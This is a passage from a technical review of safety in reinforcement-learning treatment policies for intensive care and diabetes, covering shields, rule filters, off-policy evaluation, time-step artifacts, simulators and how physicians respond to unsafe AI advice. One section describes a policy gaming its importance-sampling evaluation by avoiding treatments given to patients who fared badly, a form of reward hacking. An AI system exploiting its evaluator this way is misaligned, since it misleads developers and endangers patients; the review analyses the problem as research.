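A filter with fixed rules cannot predict how a particular patient will respond. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tests a shield designed to do so. The simulated patients have type 1 diabetes, type 2 diabetes with an insulin pump, or type 2 without one. Every five minutes, the policy can recommend a dose of insulin, a meal, both or neither.

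The team began with eight algorithms that limit expected harm during training, including several that use the multiplier method. They trained each policy on one simulated patient for each combination of age group and diabetes type, then tested it on nine others. The goals were to keep glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) more than 80% of the time and a glucose risk index below 5.

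Seven of the eight algorithms met both goals on average for the patients they had trained on, but none met either goal on the new patients. Time in range for those seven fell from 83–89% to 74–78%, a loss of two to three hours a day. The eighth algorithm kept glucose in range less than 40% of the time even for the patients it had trained on.

All the algorithms learned by trying doses in the simulator, but the doses they learned suited one patient's sensitivity to insulin. A limit on average harm for that patient gives little assurance about harm to others. Training on more patients would probably have reduced this problem.

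#### How the shield works

The shield works differently depending on the current glucose level:

- **Below 60 mg/dL**, it blocks insulin and gives carbohydrate, whatever the policy recommends.
- **From 60 to just under 80**, it is switched off and the policy acts alone.
- **At 80 or above**, it takes the policy's most probable insulin doses, combines each with every meal size, and predicts glucose for the next two hours. It penalises any combination that is predicted to take glucose below 80 or above an upper threshold, which is set somewhat below 180.

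The prediction model has learned several typical patterns of glucose change and combines them to fit the patient's recent readings. In the simulator, its typical error over two hours was about 4 mg/dL.

The penalty lowers the logarithm of a treatment's probability by a finite amount, so a risky treatment becomes less likely but stays possible. Suppose the policy gives a risky dose a probability of 90% and a safe one 10%. A penalty of 2 lowers the risky dose to 55%, and a penalty of 5 lowers it to 6%. At 6% per decision, the policy has about a 70% chance of choosing the risky dose at least once in 20 decisions.

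Kwon and colleagues switched the shield off between 60 and 80 because small errors in the readings made it recommend carbohydrate repeatedly. A separate rule in the simulator blocks insulin below 70, which covers half of this gap. Between 70 and 80, the policy can still recommend insulin with no check on where glucose is heading, although a falling level in this range is an important warning.

#### What the shield achieved

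The table shows how adding the shield changed the results on the new patients.

| Simulated patients | Average gain in time in range, in percentage points | Range across the eight algorithms | Algorithms with more variable glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 4.5 | −0.2 to 8.1 | 0 |
| Type 2 with pump | 7.8 | 2.0 to 14.2 | 2 |
| Type 2 without pump | 4.4 | 0.7 to 11.8 | 3 |

The averages are calculated from the results for each algorithm. For type 1 diabetes, the paper reports an average gain of 6.1 points, which is close to the average when the two algorithms that got slightly worse are excluded.

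The shield helped most policies, but it did not fix bad ones. The algorithm that had failed in training still kept glucose in range only 35% to 45% of the time. The shield can only reorder options that already have a high probability under the policy, so it helps little when all of them are poor.

In the same study, a shield with fixed rules often did worse than no shield. It gave large insulin doses when glucose was high, which pushed glucose too low, and the policy then recommended a meal that raised it again. Each intervention was sensible for the current reading, but together they made glucose swing up and down.

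The paper proves a guarantee for the predictive shield. Suppose that, with a probability of at least 1 − α, the model never overestimates glucose by more than 10 mg/dL in the next two hours. Then if it predicts that glucose will stay at 80 or above, the real level will stay at 70 or above with at least that probability. The proof is sound, but we cannot tell from a typical error of 4 mg/dL how often the largest error within two hours exceeds 10. The guarantee also covers only one decision at a time, so with α at 1%, about three of a day's 288 decisions could still be followed by low glucose.

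The model's training data came from the same simulator used to test it. Kwon and colleagues warn that an unannounced meal or sudden stress could make its forecasts wrong, and they call for tests on real patients' data.

### When a permitted treatment still does harm

A filter guarantees only that the recommended treatment satisfies the encoded rule. The patient's outcome depends on their response to the treatment, on later treatments and on whether the recorded values were correct.

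Insulin doses that each pass the check can still add up to harm. Suppose the rules allow at most 4 units per dose and no insulin when glucose is below 70. Three 4-unit doses given an hour apart comply if glucose is at least 70 each time, but much of the first two is still active when the patient receives the third. A better rule would count the insulin still active in the body. Even a predictive shield can miss the harm if it predicts only two hours ahead, because rapid-acting insulin works for longer than that.

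Some rules depend on what happened earlier, such as never giving a drug to a patient who has had an allergic reaction to it. Den Hengst describes how a program can enforce these rules with an automaton, a simple device that tracks which relevant events have occurred. The filter checks each treatment against those events and the patient's current condition.

A shield with a complete model of what each action can lead to can also forbid actions that would make a later violation unavoidable. The thesis gives the example of a car leaving a car park through a gate, where the program can work out every possible sequence in advance. Nobody has such a model of a patient, so a medical shield has to rely on a learned one.

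Even the simplest rule can fail if its inputs are wrong. For the 170-centimetre man in the earlier example, the limit of 8.5 millilitres per kilogram allows 561 millilitres per breath. If someone records his height as 190 centimetres, the program calculates a predicted weight of 84 kilograms and allows 716 millilitres. That is 10.8 millilitres per kilogram of his correct predicted weight, but it would be logged as compliant. Wrong glucose readings can cause a shield to fail in the same way. If a sensor reads 10% too high, a true level of 75 appears as about 82, which uses up most of the shield's 10-point safety margin before the model makes any error.

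A filter can also forbid every treatment. Suppose one rule limits the size of each breath, another limits the breathing rate, and a third requires enough ventilation to keep the blood from becoming too acidic. A patient with badly damaged lungs may need more air per minute than the first two rules allow. The program still has to choose some setting for the ventilator.

The developer has to decide in advance what the program does when the rules forbid every treatment. It could choose the treatment that breaks the least important rule, but someone must first rank the rules. It could imitate clinicians, as den Hengst and colleagues' program did when it had no probabilities left to scale up, but then it no longer guarantees compliance with the rules. For a system that advises clinicians, the safest choice is probably to make no recommendation and show which rules conflict. These patients are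 difficult to treat, and a clinician can examine them for facts that the record lacks.

### When clinicians seldom followed the rule

A rule can forbid the treatments that are most common in the patient records. Yu and colleagues cite one study in which only about 37% to 42% of patients received lung-protective ventilation, and another in which patients met important oxygen targets only 40% of the time. If most clinicians departed from a guideline, a filter that enforces it removes the treatments with the most data and leaves the policy to choose among those with less.

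In the earlier example of eleven equally good treatments, a rule against the common one would leave only the ten that clinicians had each given to six patients. The policy would then probably pick one with a perfect record, and the filter cannot detect that the record is due to luck.

In the ventilation study, the counts of chosen settings imply that between 48% and 66% of clinicians' test decisions satisfied the filter. The exact figure depends on how many decisions broke both the tidal volume rule and the oxygen and pressure rule. When the filter acts during learning, the algorithm gives every forbidden treatment a value of minus infinity and doesn't update that value from the records, so roughly a third to a half of the recorded decisions contribute nothing to the Q-values.

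The filter can still increase the average amount of data per option. The training set held about 99,000 decisions, or 0.4 for each combination of patient group and treatment. If clinicians complied as often in the training data as in the test data, the permitted combinations averaged between 1.0 and 1.4 decisions each, which is still far too few to estimate a treatment's effect. Most of the removed options were rare, so the learner also has fewer options that look good only by chance. But the filter removed some very common options too, including one pairing of oxygen and pressure that accounted for 20% of clinicians' test decisions.

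The conflict is worse when a developer combines a filter with a method that stays close to recorded treatment. *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Ventilator Settings for Patients on Invasive Mechanical Ventilation* describes EZ-Vent, a ventilation policy that uses one such method, batch-constrained Q-learning. Suppose a developer added the guideline filter to a policy like this, and that in one patient state clinicians had given 180 patients a tidal volume of 9 millilitres per kilogram and 12 patients 6. With a threshold of 0.1, the learning method removes the smaller volume because 12 ÷ 180 is about 0.07. The guideline filter removes the larger volume because it exceeds 8.5, so no option remains.

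The developer could apply the guideline first and then compare each treatment with the most common permitted one. The smaller volume would stay on the list, but its Q-value would still depend on 12 patients. Conservative Q-learning avoids an empty list, but it lowers the estimates for all rarely given treatments, including those the guideline recommends.

When data are scarce, a trial-based rule may still be the best evidence available. If clinicians used small breaths mainly for their sickest patients, confounding would make small breaths look harmful, and a learner without a filter would avoid them. More records would not correct this mistake, but a filter based on the trial can prevent it because the trial assigned patients to small or large breaths at random. The trial does not show which of the 72 permitted combinations suits a particular patient, so the policy still depends on the records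 for that choice.

### When a strict rule blocks a better treatment

Roggeveen and colleagues concede that their filter blocks options that may be better but riskier, so clinicians can sometimes do better than the restricted policy. The policy chooses a setting every hour, and the filter lets it move only one range at a time, which prevents necessary jumps as well as reckless ones. If a patient on 21% to 40% oxygen suddenly needs more than 80%, the policy would take about three hours to get there, and the patient could die before then.

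Den Hengst points out that the best policy that obeys a set of rules never earns more expected reward than the best policy without them. If a guideline forbids the treatment a particular patient needs, a strict filter makes that patient's outcome worse, and better learning cannot fix this.

However, that comparison assumes the learner's value estimates are correct. If the forbidden treatment looks best only because its estimate is inflated, removing it can improve the real outcome while lowering the estimated one. The slight loss of estimated reward in the ventilation study could mean that the rules blocked the best treatment for some patients, or that they blocked treatments with inflated estimates. The effective sample size is near zero, so there is too little relevant data in the records to tell which explanation is correct.

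If the system only advises clinicians, they can still raise the oxygen to 100% at once, even when the filter blocks that recommendation. A missing recommendation does less harm than a dangerous one if the clinician notices that the system has nothing suitable to offer. This protection is lost if the system acts by itself, or if clinicians on a busy ward follow its advice without much thought.

A strict filter is also easier to inspect than a penalty. Clinicians could read all 72 permitted combinations before anyone used the ventilation policy, and would probably notice that the high pressures were missing. They cannot check a penalty this way because its effect depends on thousands of estimated values.

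Strict rules can also differ between patients. *Invasive ventilation and closed-loop ventilation in critically ill patients* reports that, in patients with acute brain injury, ventilators that adjust their own settings in response to measurements delivered more breaths within protective limits than conventional ventilation did. This shows that a machine can keep real patients within limits when it measures the result and corrects it quickly, although these ventilators do not use a policy learned from old records.

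Meuwese and colleagues suggest deciding how wide such ventilation limits should be in the way test pilots approach an aircraft's limits, starting from conditions known to be safe and moving outward gradually. A treatment policy could start with a strict filter, and its developers could relax one rule at a time as trials showed that patients benefited.

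## What old records can and cannot show about safety

Developers who have added penalties, limits or filters to a policy still need to know how patients would do under it. Most use off-policy evaluation, which estimates from old records how a new policy would have performed. They can work out exactly what the policy would have recommended for each past patient, but estimating how those patients would have fared is much harder because most of them were treated differently.

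### Reweighting the recorded patients

Importance sampling gives more weight to the patients whose recorded treatment the new policy would probably have chosen. The weight of patient i is a product over all the decisions t in that patient's stay:

wᵢ = ∏ π(aₜ | sₜ) / β(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π is the probability that the new policy gives the recorded treatment, and β is the probability that clinicians give it. Suppose a patient's stay had two decisions, and the policy would have made the recorded choices with probabilities of 90% and 80%, and clinicians with 60% and 40%. The weight is (0.9/0.6) × (0.8/0.4) = 1.5 × 2 = 3, so the patient counts three times.

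If Gᵢ is the patient's total discounted reward and N the number of patients, the ordinary and weighted estimates of the policy's value are:

V̂ = (1/N) Σ wᵢGᵢ  (ordinary)

V̂ = Σ wᵢGᵢ / Σ wᵢ  (weighted)

The ordinary estimate is correct on average if the probabilities are right, the records include everything that influenced both treatment and outcome, and clinicians gave each treatment the policy uses at least some of the time. Even then, a single estimate can be far off. Suppose a patient's record contains ten treatment choices, and clinicians had a 10% chance of making each one. If the policy always makes the same choices, that patient has a weight of ten billion. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* reports ordinary estimates for a sepsis policy that were many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100.

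The weighted estimate always stays between the worst and best recorded outcomes. It therefore looks more reasonable, but it uses the same few patients.

### How many patients count

A fixed policy always gives the same treatment in the same state. A patient who received anything else, even once, gets a weight of zero. The table shows how many of 20,000 recorded patients would match such a policy at every step, assuming that agreement at one step doesn't depend on agreement at another.

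| Agreement with clinicians at each step | Matching patients, 10 decisions | Matching patients, 18 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.1 | practically none |
| 50% | 20 | 0.1 |
| 70% | 565 | 33 |
| 90% | 6,974 | 3,002 |

At 30% agreement, a developer would need about 170,000 patients to expect a single match over ten decisions.

Even the matching patients don't all count equally. The effective sample size allows for this:

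effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

If 100 patients match the policy and have equal weights, the effective sample size is 100. If one of them has a weight of 100 and the other 99 each have a weight of 1, it is 199² / 10,099, or about 4, and that one patient's outcome has just over half of the total weight in the estimate.

The same paper tested its sepsis policy on 3,855 patients and found that, on average, only 25 had a weight above zero, so the effective sample size could be no higher than that. Even a policy that always made the clinicians' most common choice matched only 167 patients. The 25 patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for all patients. The estimate therefore included very little data from long, complicated stays, where a policy has the most chances to do harm.

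With 25 patients and a death rate of about 21%, the standard error is 8 percentage points, so the estimate could not show whether a policy raises or lowers the death rate. Rare harms are even harder to detect. If a policy seriously injured 5% of patients, there would be a 28% chance of finding no injuries among 25 patients.

A policy that spreads its choices over several treatments keeps more patients in the estimate, as it did in the ventilation filter study. Developers can also require a minimum effective sample size before they consider a policy, but a policy can meet that minimum and still score well because the estimate leaves out patients who did badly.

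### When a policy exploits the evaluator

Suppose the records hold 1,000 patients, half with mild illness and half with severe illness, and each needs one decision. Of the mild cases, 95% survive whatever treatment they receive, and clinicians gave half of them treatment A. Of the severe cases, 40% survived under the clinicians' treatments. A new policy gives A to mild cases and gives severe cases a treatment that no severe patient in the records received. Only 20% of severe cases would survive with that treatment.

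The 250 patients with mild illness who received A each have a weight of 2, and everyone else has a weight of 0, so the weighted estimate of survival is 95%. But only 57.5% of patients would actually survive under the policy, compared with 67.5% under the clinicians. The effective sample size is 250, which is fairly large.

A learner that maximises an importance-sampling estimate can raise its score by choosing better treatments, or by avoiding whatever clinicians gave to the patients who did badly. If the resulting policy avoids the treatments given in all the severe cases, it can score well because none of those cases count in the estimate. *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions* (Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill, 2022) identified this problem. This form of reward hacking exploits the evaluation, so it can happen even if the reward is faultless.

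Similarly, the no-drug policy scores high in sepsis because clinicians rarely leave critically ill patients untreated. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) gives this as one reason for not using statistical off-policy evaluation at all.

Some obvious remedies fail:

- **Holding back some patients for validation.** The held-back patients include severe cases who received the same common treatments, so avoiding those treatments raises the score there too.
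- **Changing the reward scale.** Ordinary importance sampling counts the missing patients as zero, which on a scale from −100 to 100 equals 50% survival and beats the recorded 40%. Scoring death as 0 removes this advantage. It makes no difference to the weighted estimate, which ignores missing patients.
- **Allowing only treatments that clinicians probably use.** Developers have to estimate those probabilities, and a model may give a treatment a fair probability in a state where no similar patient received it.

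A better check is to calculate the average weight within each group of similar patients, which should be close to 1. In the example, the average is 1 for mild cases and 0 for severe ones. Liu and colleagues' method allows a treatment only if clinicians gave it to a recorded patient in a similar condition, which keeps these averages from falling to zero.

They tested it in a brain tumour simulator, where the policy decides every month for 30 months whether to give chemotherapy. In one version, the policy's inputs left out some of what affects the tumour. They estimated each policy's value from 1,000 simulated records, then ran each policy to find its true value. On their scale, 0 is the value of a random policy and 100 is the value of the best policy found by trial and error.

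| How the team obtained the policy | Estimated value | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Maximising the estimate, similar patients' treatments only | 95 | 96 |
| Maximising the estimate, probable treatments only | 93 | 77 |
| Maximising the estimate, no such restriction | 93 | 77 |
| A pessimistic form of Q-learning | 94 | 20 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 94 | 14 |

The estimates are almost identical, although the true values range from 14 to 96. A developer with only the records would have had no reason to prefer the best policy to the worst. The last two methods don't maximise the importance-sampling estimate, so learning to avoid patients can't fully explain the gaps between their estimated and true values. Both methods assume that the policy has all the relevant information, and both did much better in a version where it did.

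Liu and colleagues also applied their method to 14,971 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III. On the test patients, the policy's estimated score was 92.3, compared with 81.1 for the clinicians. The effective sample size was 437 out of 2,995, far better than 25. But nobody could run this policy to check the estimate, and hidden confounding could inflate it no matter how many patients received treatment that matched the policy.

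Choosing among finished policies creates a similar bias. The AI Clinician's developers picked one of 500 candidate models using patients held back from training. If 500 policies were equally good and their estimates had independent errors, the highest estimate would be about three standard errors too high. Testing the winner on new patients, as the developers did with records from other hospitals, removes this error but not the advantage a policy gains by avoiding patients who did badly.

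### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation avoids the shortage of matching patients by learning from single steps instead of whole stays. A network estimates Q-values for the finished policy. For each recorded step, the target is

r + γ Σ π(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′)

where the sum runs over all treatments a′ in the next state. The network adjusts Q(s, a) to reduce the squared difference from the target, and the program recalculates the targets and repeats. The policy's estimated value is the average Q-value of its choices in the patients' first states.

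Fitted Q-evaluation uses the Q-learning target but averages over the policy's own choices instead of taking the maximum. Suppose the next state has a common treatment correctly valued at 60 and a rare one valued at 100 because the few patients who received it happened to do well. Q-learning uses the 100, for a target of 99. If the policy gives the common treatment 90% of the time, fitted Q-evaluation uses 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 100 = 64, for a target of about 63. But a policy trained by Q-learning always picks the rare treatment, so the target is 99 again. Evaluating a policy on the same records used to train it can therefore repeat the overestimate.

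The method also produces a number for every policy, however little data there is. A network can extrapolate to a treatment nobody received without any sign that it is doing so, whereas an effective sample size of 25 is at least a visible warning that the data are limited.

Fitted Q-evaluation is still an improvement on reading a policy's value from the learner's own Q-values. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, compared the two methods in about 450 training runs on data from a Korean stroke registry. The main analysis covered 44,894 patients, each with two decisions about drugs to prevent further clots. The learner's own Q-values gave estimates 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation. Importance sampling was not a usable alternative, because even with only two decisions its effective sample size was 0.21% of the patients.

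Fitted Q-evaluation could still attribute good outcomes to treatment when they were due to mild illness. In 35,744 patients with a year of follow-up, it gave the learned policy an advantage of 0.0133 over physicians, or about 0.08 points on a disability scale from 0 to 6. Rhee then adjusted each patient's outcome by subtracting the outcome a model had predicted from their condition before treatment. The advantage fell to −0.0004.

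The subtracted number is the same whichever treatment the patient receives, so it cannot change which policy is better. A learner and an evaluator that had fully adjusted for severity should therefore have found about the same advantage as before. Rhee estimates that the adjustment could hide about a quarter of a real benefit, which is too little to explain why the whole advantage disappeared.

One estimated gain was statistically significant before the reward was adjusted but not after. When the reward combined disability after three months with an extra penalty for early deterioration, the estimated gain was 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). After adjustment, it was 0.0025 (p = 0.29). This comparison isolates the effect of the adjustment less well, because the adjusted reward also dropped a separate penalty for death.

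*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) points out that clinicians often stop vasopressors because a patient is moving to comfort care, and that intensive-care records don't label these cases. Across studies, between 0% and 84% of patients who died in intensive care had life-sustaining treatment withdrawn first. When the records show a dose falling to zero before a death, an evaluator may attribute the death to stopping the drug. Scoring a policy by how often it agrees with clinicians would instead reward it for stopping the drug, even if it would do the same to a similar patient who wants to live.

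### Random policies that outscore clinicians

Luo and colleagues tested the evaluation methods on policies that no clinician would follow. They compared ten policies on MIMIC-III sepsis data, using nine measures, 13 groups of patients, three rewards and five random starting points, for a total of 17,550 evaluations. Five of the policies ignored the patient's condition.

The table shows some results for all test patients. The reward is based on an early-warning score, and values closer to zero are better. The doubly robust method starts from a learned value estimate and corrects it with importance weights. In theory, its result is correct if either the learned estimate or the weights are correct.

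| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians (recorded average) | −4.39 | −4.39 |
| Any of the 25 treatments at random | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| At random, as often as clinicians used each treatment | −3.78 | −0.30 |
| No drugs | −4.58 | −1.55 |
| No drugs or the highest doses, at random | −4.58 | −0.54 |
| Highest doses for everyone | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| Imitation of clinicians | −4.22 | −0.36 |
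| Conservative Q-learning | −4.10 | −0.71 |
| Deep Q-network | −3.79 | −0.14 |

Choosing treatments at random scores higher than the clinicians under weighted importance sampling. Every policy scores higher than the clinicians under the doubly robust method, and giving every patient the highest doses of fluid and vasopressor ranks second, behind the deep Q-network. Two very different policies, giving no drugs and choosing randomly between no drugs and the highest doses, have exactly the same importance-sampling score, presumably because the same few patients dominate both estimates.

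The deep Q-network would have looked like a success without the random policies for comparison, because it had the best doubly robust score and nearly the best importance-sampling score. But its agreement with clinicians was only 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.31 for imitation.

Errors in the estimated probabilities of the clinicians' choices are part of the problem. Rare choices produce the largest weights, and Luo and colleagues found that the model's errors were also largest for these choices. If the true probability of a choice is 2% and the model estimates 1%, the weight doubles. Ten such errors in one stay multiply the weight by 1,024. A standard correction for over- or underconfident probabilities made the largest weights even larger.

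The study used one dataset and simple linear models, so the exact ranking may not hold elsewhere. Other researchers can still use its practical suggestion, which is to run some deliberately senseless policies through the evaluation and distrust the method if those policies score higher than the clinicians.

Plotting mortality against the difference between the recommended dose and the dose given can make a bad policy look good. Some studies use this plot and take lowest mortality at zero difference as a sign that the policy recommends the right doses. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* drew the plot for a learned policy, a random policy and a policy of never treating, and all three had the same U shape. For vasopressors, the curves were indistinguishable. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, and most of the dose levels are so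 small that nearly any recommendation is close to zero. The plot therefore mostly shows that patients who received little treatment tended to survive.

### What four-hour steps do to cause and effect

All of these methods assume that the data record events in the order they happened. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) tested what happens when researchers sort events into fixed time steps, and found that 43 of 50 published studies had used data sorted this way.

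Suppose a nurse measures high glucose at 10:10 and raises the insulin dose at 10:24. Careful researchers pair each step's treatment with the measurements from the step before, to avoid describing the patient with measurements taken after the treatment. With hourly steps that start on the hour, the higher dose then appears to respond to the glucose level between 9:00 and 10:00. The high reading is recorded in the next state, as if the insulin had caused it.

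Frost and colleagues looked for glucose readings followed by dose changes in the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions. They found 39,342 cases in which clinicians raised the dose after a high reading, typically 14 minutes later, and 2,049 in which they lowered or stopped it after a low one, typically 8 minutes later. Over 70% of these pairs fell within a single time step, which reversed their order. Longer steps reversed more pairs. A reading and a dose change 14 minutes apart have about a 77% chance of falling within the same step if steps last one hour, and a 94% chance if they last four hours.

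Averaging also hid dangerous readings. If a patient's glucose is 50 milligrams per decilitre for half of a step and 150 for the other half, the average is a healthy 100.

The team measured the effect on policies in a simulator of type 1 diabetes with 30 virtual patients. They trained a competent but imperfect policy to stand in for the clinician. It made decisions at random intervals of ten minutes to two hours and produced ten million steps of data. The team then trained three kinds of policy on the original data and on versions with regular time steps. They repeated each experiment 50 times and tested the resulting policies on six virtual patients kept out of training.

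Policies trained on the original data with implicit and conservative Q-learning did substantially better than the stand-in clinician. Every policy trained on four-hour steps did worse than the care it had learned from, and up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original data. Policies trained on two-hour steps did better than those trained on four-hour steps, but no better than the stand-in clinician.

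On the same time-stepped data, fitted Q-evaluation predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as the stand-in clinician's for policies that actually matched that clinician or did worse. A hospital relying on these forecasts could have started a trial of a harmful policy. On the original data, the forecasts were reasonably accurate.

So fitted Q-evaluation can work, but the test conditions were favorable. The simulator produced 50 times as many steps as the AI Clinician had to learn from, which was about 200,000. Decisions in the simulator also came at random times, whereas clinicians act sooner when a patient deteriorates. Fixed time steps could therefore be more harmful in a hospital, because they erase information about how worried the clinicians were. Frost and colleagues caution, however, that their simpler simulator may exaggerate the effect.

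Most sepsis policies use four-hour steps. Sun and Tang's results favour shorter steps, although these results are off-policy estimates.

### Obeying a rule and keeping patients safe

Papers on constrained policies often report fewer rule violations and conclude that the policy is safer. Old records support these separate claims to very different degrees.

| Claim | How a developer could check it | What the check depends on |
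|---|---|---|
| The policy never recommends more than 8.5 millilitres per kilogram per breath | Run the policy on recorded patients and count | Correct measurements |
| Patients would keep a blood pressure of at least 65 mmHg | Predict their response to the recommended doses | Enough similar patients who received those doses |
| Fewer patients would die | Estimate outcomes under the policy | All of the above, and no hidden confounding over the whole stay |

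The first check, counting violations, requires no outcomes or matching patients. A developer with 28,000 test decisions can check every one, even if no patient received the full series of recommended treatments. Papers can therefore report violation rates precisely, but they cannot estimate deaths or injuries with the same precision.

Even a perfect count of guideline violations covers only the conditions that recorded patients were in. A filter that blocks violations also guarantees compliance in new conditions, but a policy that only learned to comply may stop complying there.

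We need evidence that a rule helps patients before we can conclude that following it makes a policy safer. If a trial has shown that smaller ventilator breaths save lives, a policy that gives smaller breaths to similar patients is probably safer in that respect. That conclusion is weaker if the policy changes some other part of treatment to satisfy the rule. For example, a policy that must limit vasopressor doses might give extra fluid instead. It would never break the rule, but patients with fluid in their lungs would get worse.

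In *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for ICU Ventilator Settings*, Chang and Kuo (2026) report that some learned policies met guidelines for removing the breathing tube more often than physicians did, especially in severely ill patients. The result is evidence that the policies can bring patients in a simulator to the recommended condition, but a patient can meet every criterion and still need the tube put back a day later.

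A policy can meet its target while a more important outcome gets worse. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning Policies for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) used 47,144 intensive-care stays to train one policy to reduce pain and another to reduce both pain and mortality. Both were associated with less pain, but the first policy's doses were positively correlated with mortality. This doesn't prove that the doses would cause deaths, since sicker patients may need more sedation, but reporting only pain would not have revealed the possible danger.

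### What simulators and benchmarks add

In a simulator, a developer can run the policy and see what happens, without having to find patients in the records whose treatment matched it. Developers can also test dangerous policies without harming anyone and check whether an evaluation method gives the right answer. For example, simulation was the only way to learn that the tumour policies with estimated values of 94 were really worth 14 and 20.

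How much a good result in a simulator means depends on how the simulator was built. The diabetes simulator that Frost and colleagues adapted models digestion, insulin sensitivity and other processes in each virtual patient. American regulators accept its results in place of animal studies before human trials of automated insulin delivery. Simulators of intensive care more often learn patients' responses from hospital records, and those that do have the same gaps as the records. Yan and colleagues' simulator, for instance, could not reliably predict the effects of extreme fluid doses.

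Wang and colleagues' *MedGym* tries to reduce this problem by combining simplified equations of physiology with a network that learns the rest. A separate simulator for each patient captures individual differences, but the data from one hospital stay include only the doses that patient received. Predictions for any other dose depend on the equations and on extrapolation.

Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing algorithms, can also miss the same problem. Wang and colleagues note that earlier treatment benchmarks, including EpiCare, ICU-Sepsis and DTR-Bench, use fixed or predefined decision times. An algorithm could lead all three and still fail when decisions come at irregular intervals. *MedGym* allows the interval to vary and reports effectiveness and safety separately, so a gain in one cannot hide a loss in the other. However, it measures safety in sepsis by lactate, not by the patient's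 outcome.

Since both approaches have weaknesses, *EHR-MPC* (2026) argues that a simulation and an off-policy estimate are stronger evidence when they agree. This is true if their errors are independent, but if both come from the same records, they can share the same confounding and missing treatments. In *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, weighted importance sampling (an off-policy estimate) and a simulation model learned from the same data both overrated the sepsis policy.

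Methods for evaluating a policy from old records often disagree. *Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU*, a thesis, compared imitation, conservative Q-learning and batch-constrained Q-learning. All three produced plausible policies that gave more vasopressor at lower blood pressures. Importance sampling and fitted Q-evaluation gave widely varying estimates of the policies' performance, with overlapping confidence intervals, so neither could establish which policy was best.

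Simulator tests are more convincing when a policy fails than when it passes. A developer can make a glucose sensor read 10% too high, hide a diagnosis or delay a dose by an hour, and check whether the constraints still protect the simulated patient. A policy that fails needs more work before anyone considers a trial. Passing shows only that the policy can handle the problems its developers thought to include, in patients who respond as the simulated ones do.

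## What happens when clinicians use the recommendations

With most treatment policies, a clinician sees the recommended dose and decides what the patient receives, so developers can argue that a competent clinician will catch any dangerous recommendation that the constraints let through. Developers cannot test this argument on old records, because the clinicians in them never saw the policy's recommendations.

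### Unsafe advice in a simulated ward

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested the argument with 38 intensive-care physicians in London, about half of whom had at least five years of experience in the field. Each physician worked alone through six patients with sepsis, in a room with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a member of the research team.

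The physician assessed the patient and chose doses of fluid and norepinephrine for the next hour. A screen then showed a recommendation that seemed to come from an AI system, with several kinds of explanation, and the physician could revise the doses. Finally, the physician said whether they would stop the recommended treatment if a machine were about to give it automatically.

The researchers had written all the recommendations themselves. Each physician saw four safe and two unsafe recommendations. The unsafe ones were extreme under- or overdoses of fluid, vasopressor or both, such as a sharp increase in vasopressor for a patient with leaking heart valves and high blood pressure. A panel of specialists checked that most clinicians would consider these doses inappropriate.

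| Physician's response | Safe advice (152 cases) | Unsafe advice (76 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Would stop the treatment | 29% | 83% |
| Asked for a senior or second opinion | 36% | 57% |
| Did either or both | not reported | 92% |

According to the paper's abstract, clinicians rejected 92% of unsafe recommendations, but this figure includes requests for help from a senior doctor. Counting those requests as rejections assumes that the senior doctor would then stop the treatment, which the experiment did not test. If we count only the physicians who would have stopped the treatment themselves, about one in six unsafe recommendations would have reached the patient.

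Junior physicians stopped 79% of unsafe recommendations and senior physicians stopped 83%, a difference that could be due to chance. Juniors asked for a second opinion more often, in 70% of cases compared with 28% for seniors, so they may be less safe on a night shift when no senior colleague is free.

In half of the unsafe cases, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change the physician's mind. The nurse persuaded two of the 38 physicians, both junior, to accept a treatment they had planned to stop. Two cases are too few to estimate how often colleagues would have this effect on a real ward.

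The advice also changed the physicians' own prescriptions. Their vasopressor dose shifted by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. For comparison, the dose that Ji and colleagues found suspicious in mildly ill patients was 0.13. Unsafe advice had the same relative influence as safe advice, but it produced a larger change because the unsafe doses were further from what the physicians had first chosen. A physician can therefore refuse a recommendation and still adjust the dose towards it, although those who adjusted most also tended to ask for help.

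Eye-tracking glasses, which worked for 19 of the physicians, recorded 37% more fixations on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe. But the physicians did not look more at the explanations, or return to the chart and monitor to find out what was wrong. Developers therefore cannot assume that adding an explanation will help physicians recognise a bad recommendation.

### Errors that are harder to notice

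Extreme doses are also the easiest errors for a filter to block. If a developer had limited the doses, physicians would never have seen most of the unsafe recommendations in this experiment. The experiment therefore shows that physicians often catch errors that a simple dose limit would also block, which is useful if the limit fails, but it doesn't show that they catch the errors a working limit would miss.

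The errors that remain are less obvious, such as a tidal volume based on the wrong height or a fluid dose chosen without accounting for recent heart surgery. Physicians would probably stop fewer than 83% of recommendations with these errors, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their strict definition of unsafe doses may have inflated the 83% figure.

The conditions also made unsafe recommendations easier to catch. The physicians had no time pressure, made one decision per patient and knew that nobody had tested the system prospectively, on new patients. A third of the recommendations were unsafe, whereas unsafe ones should be rare on a real ward.

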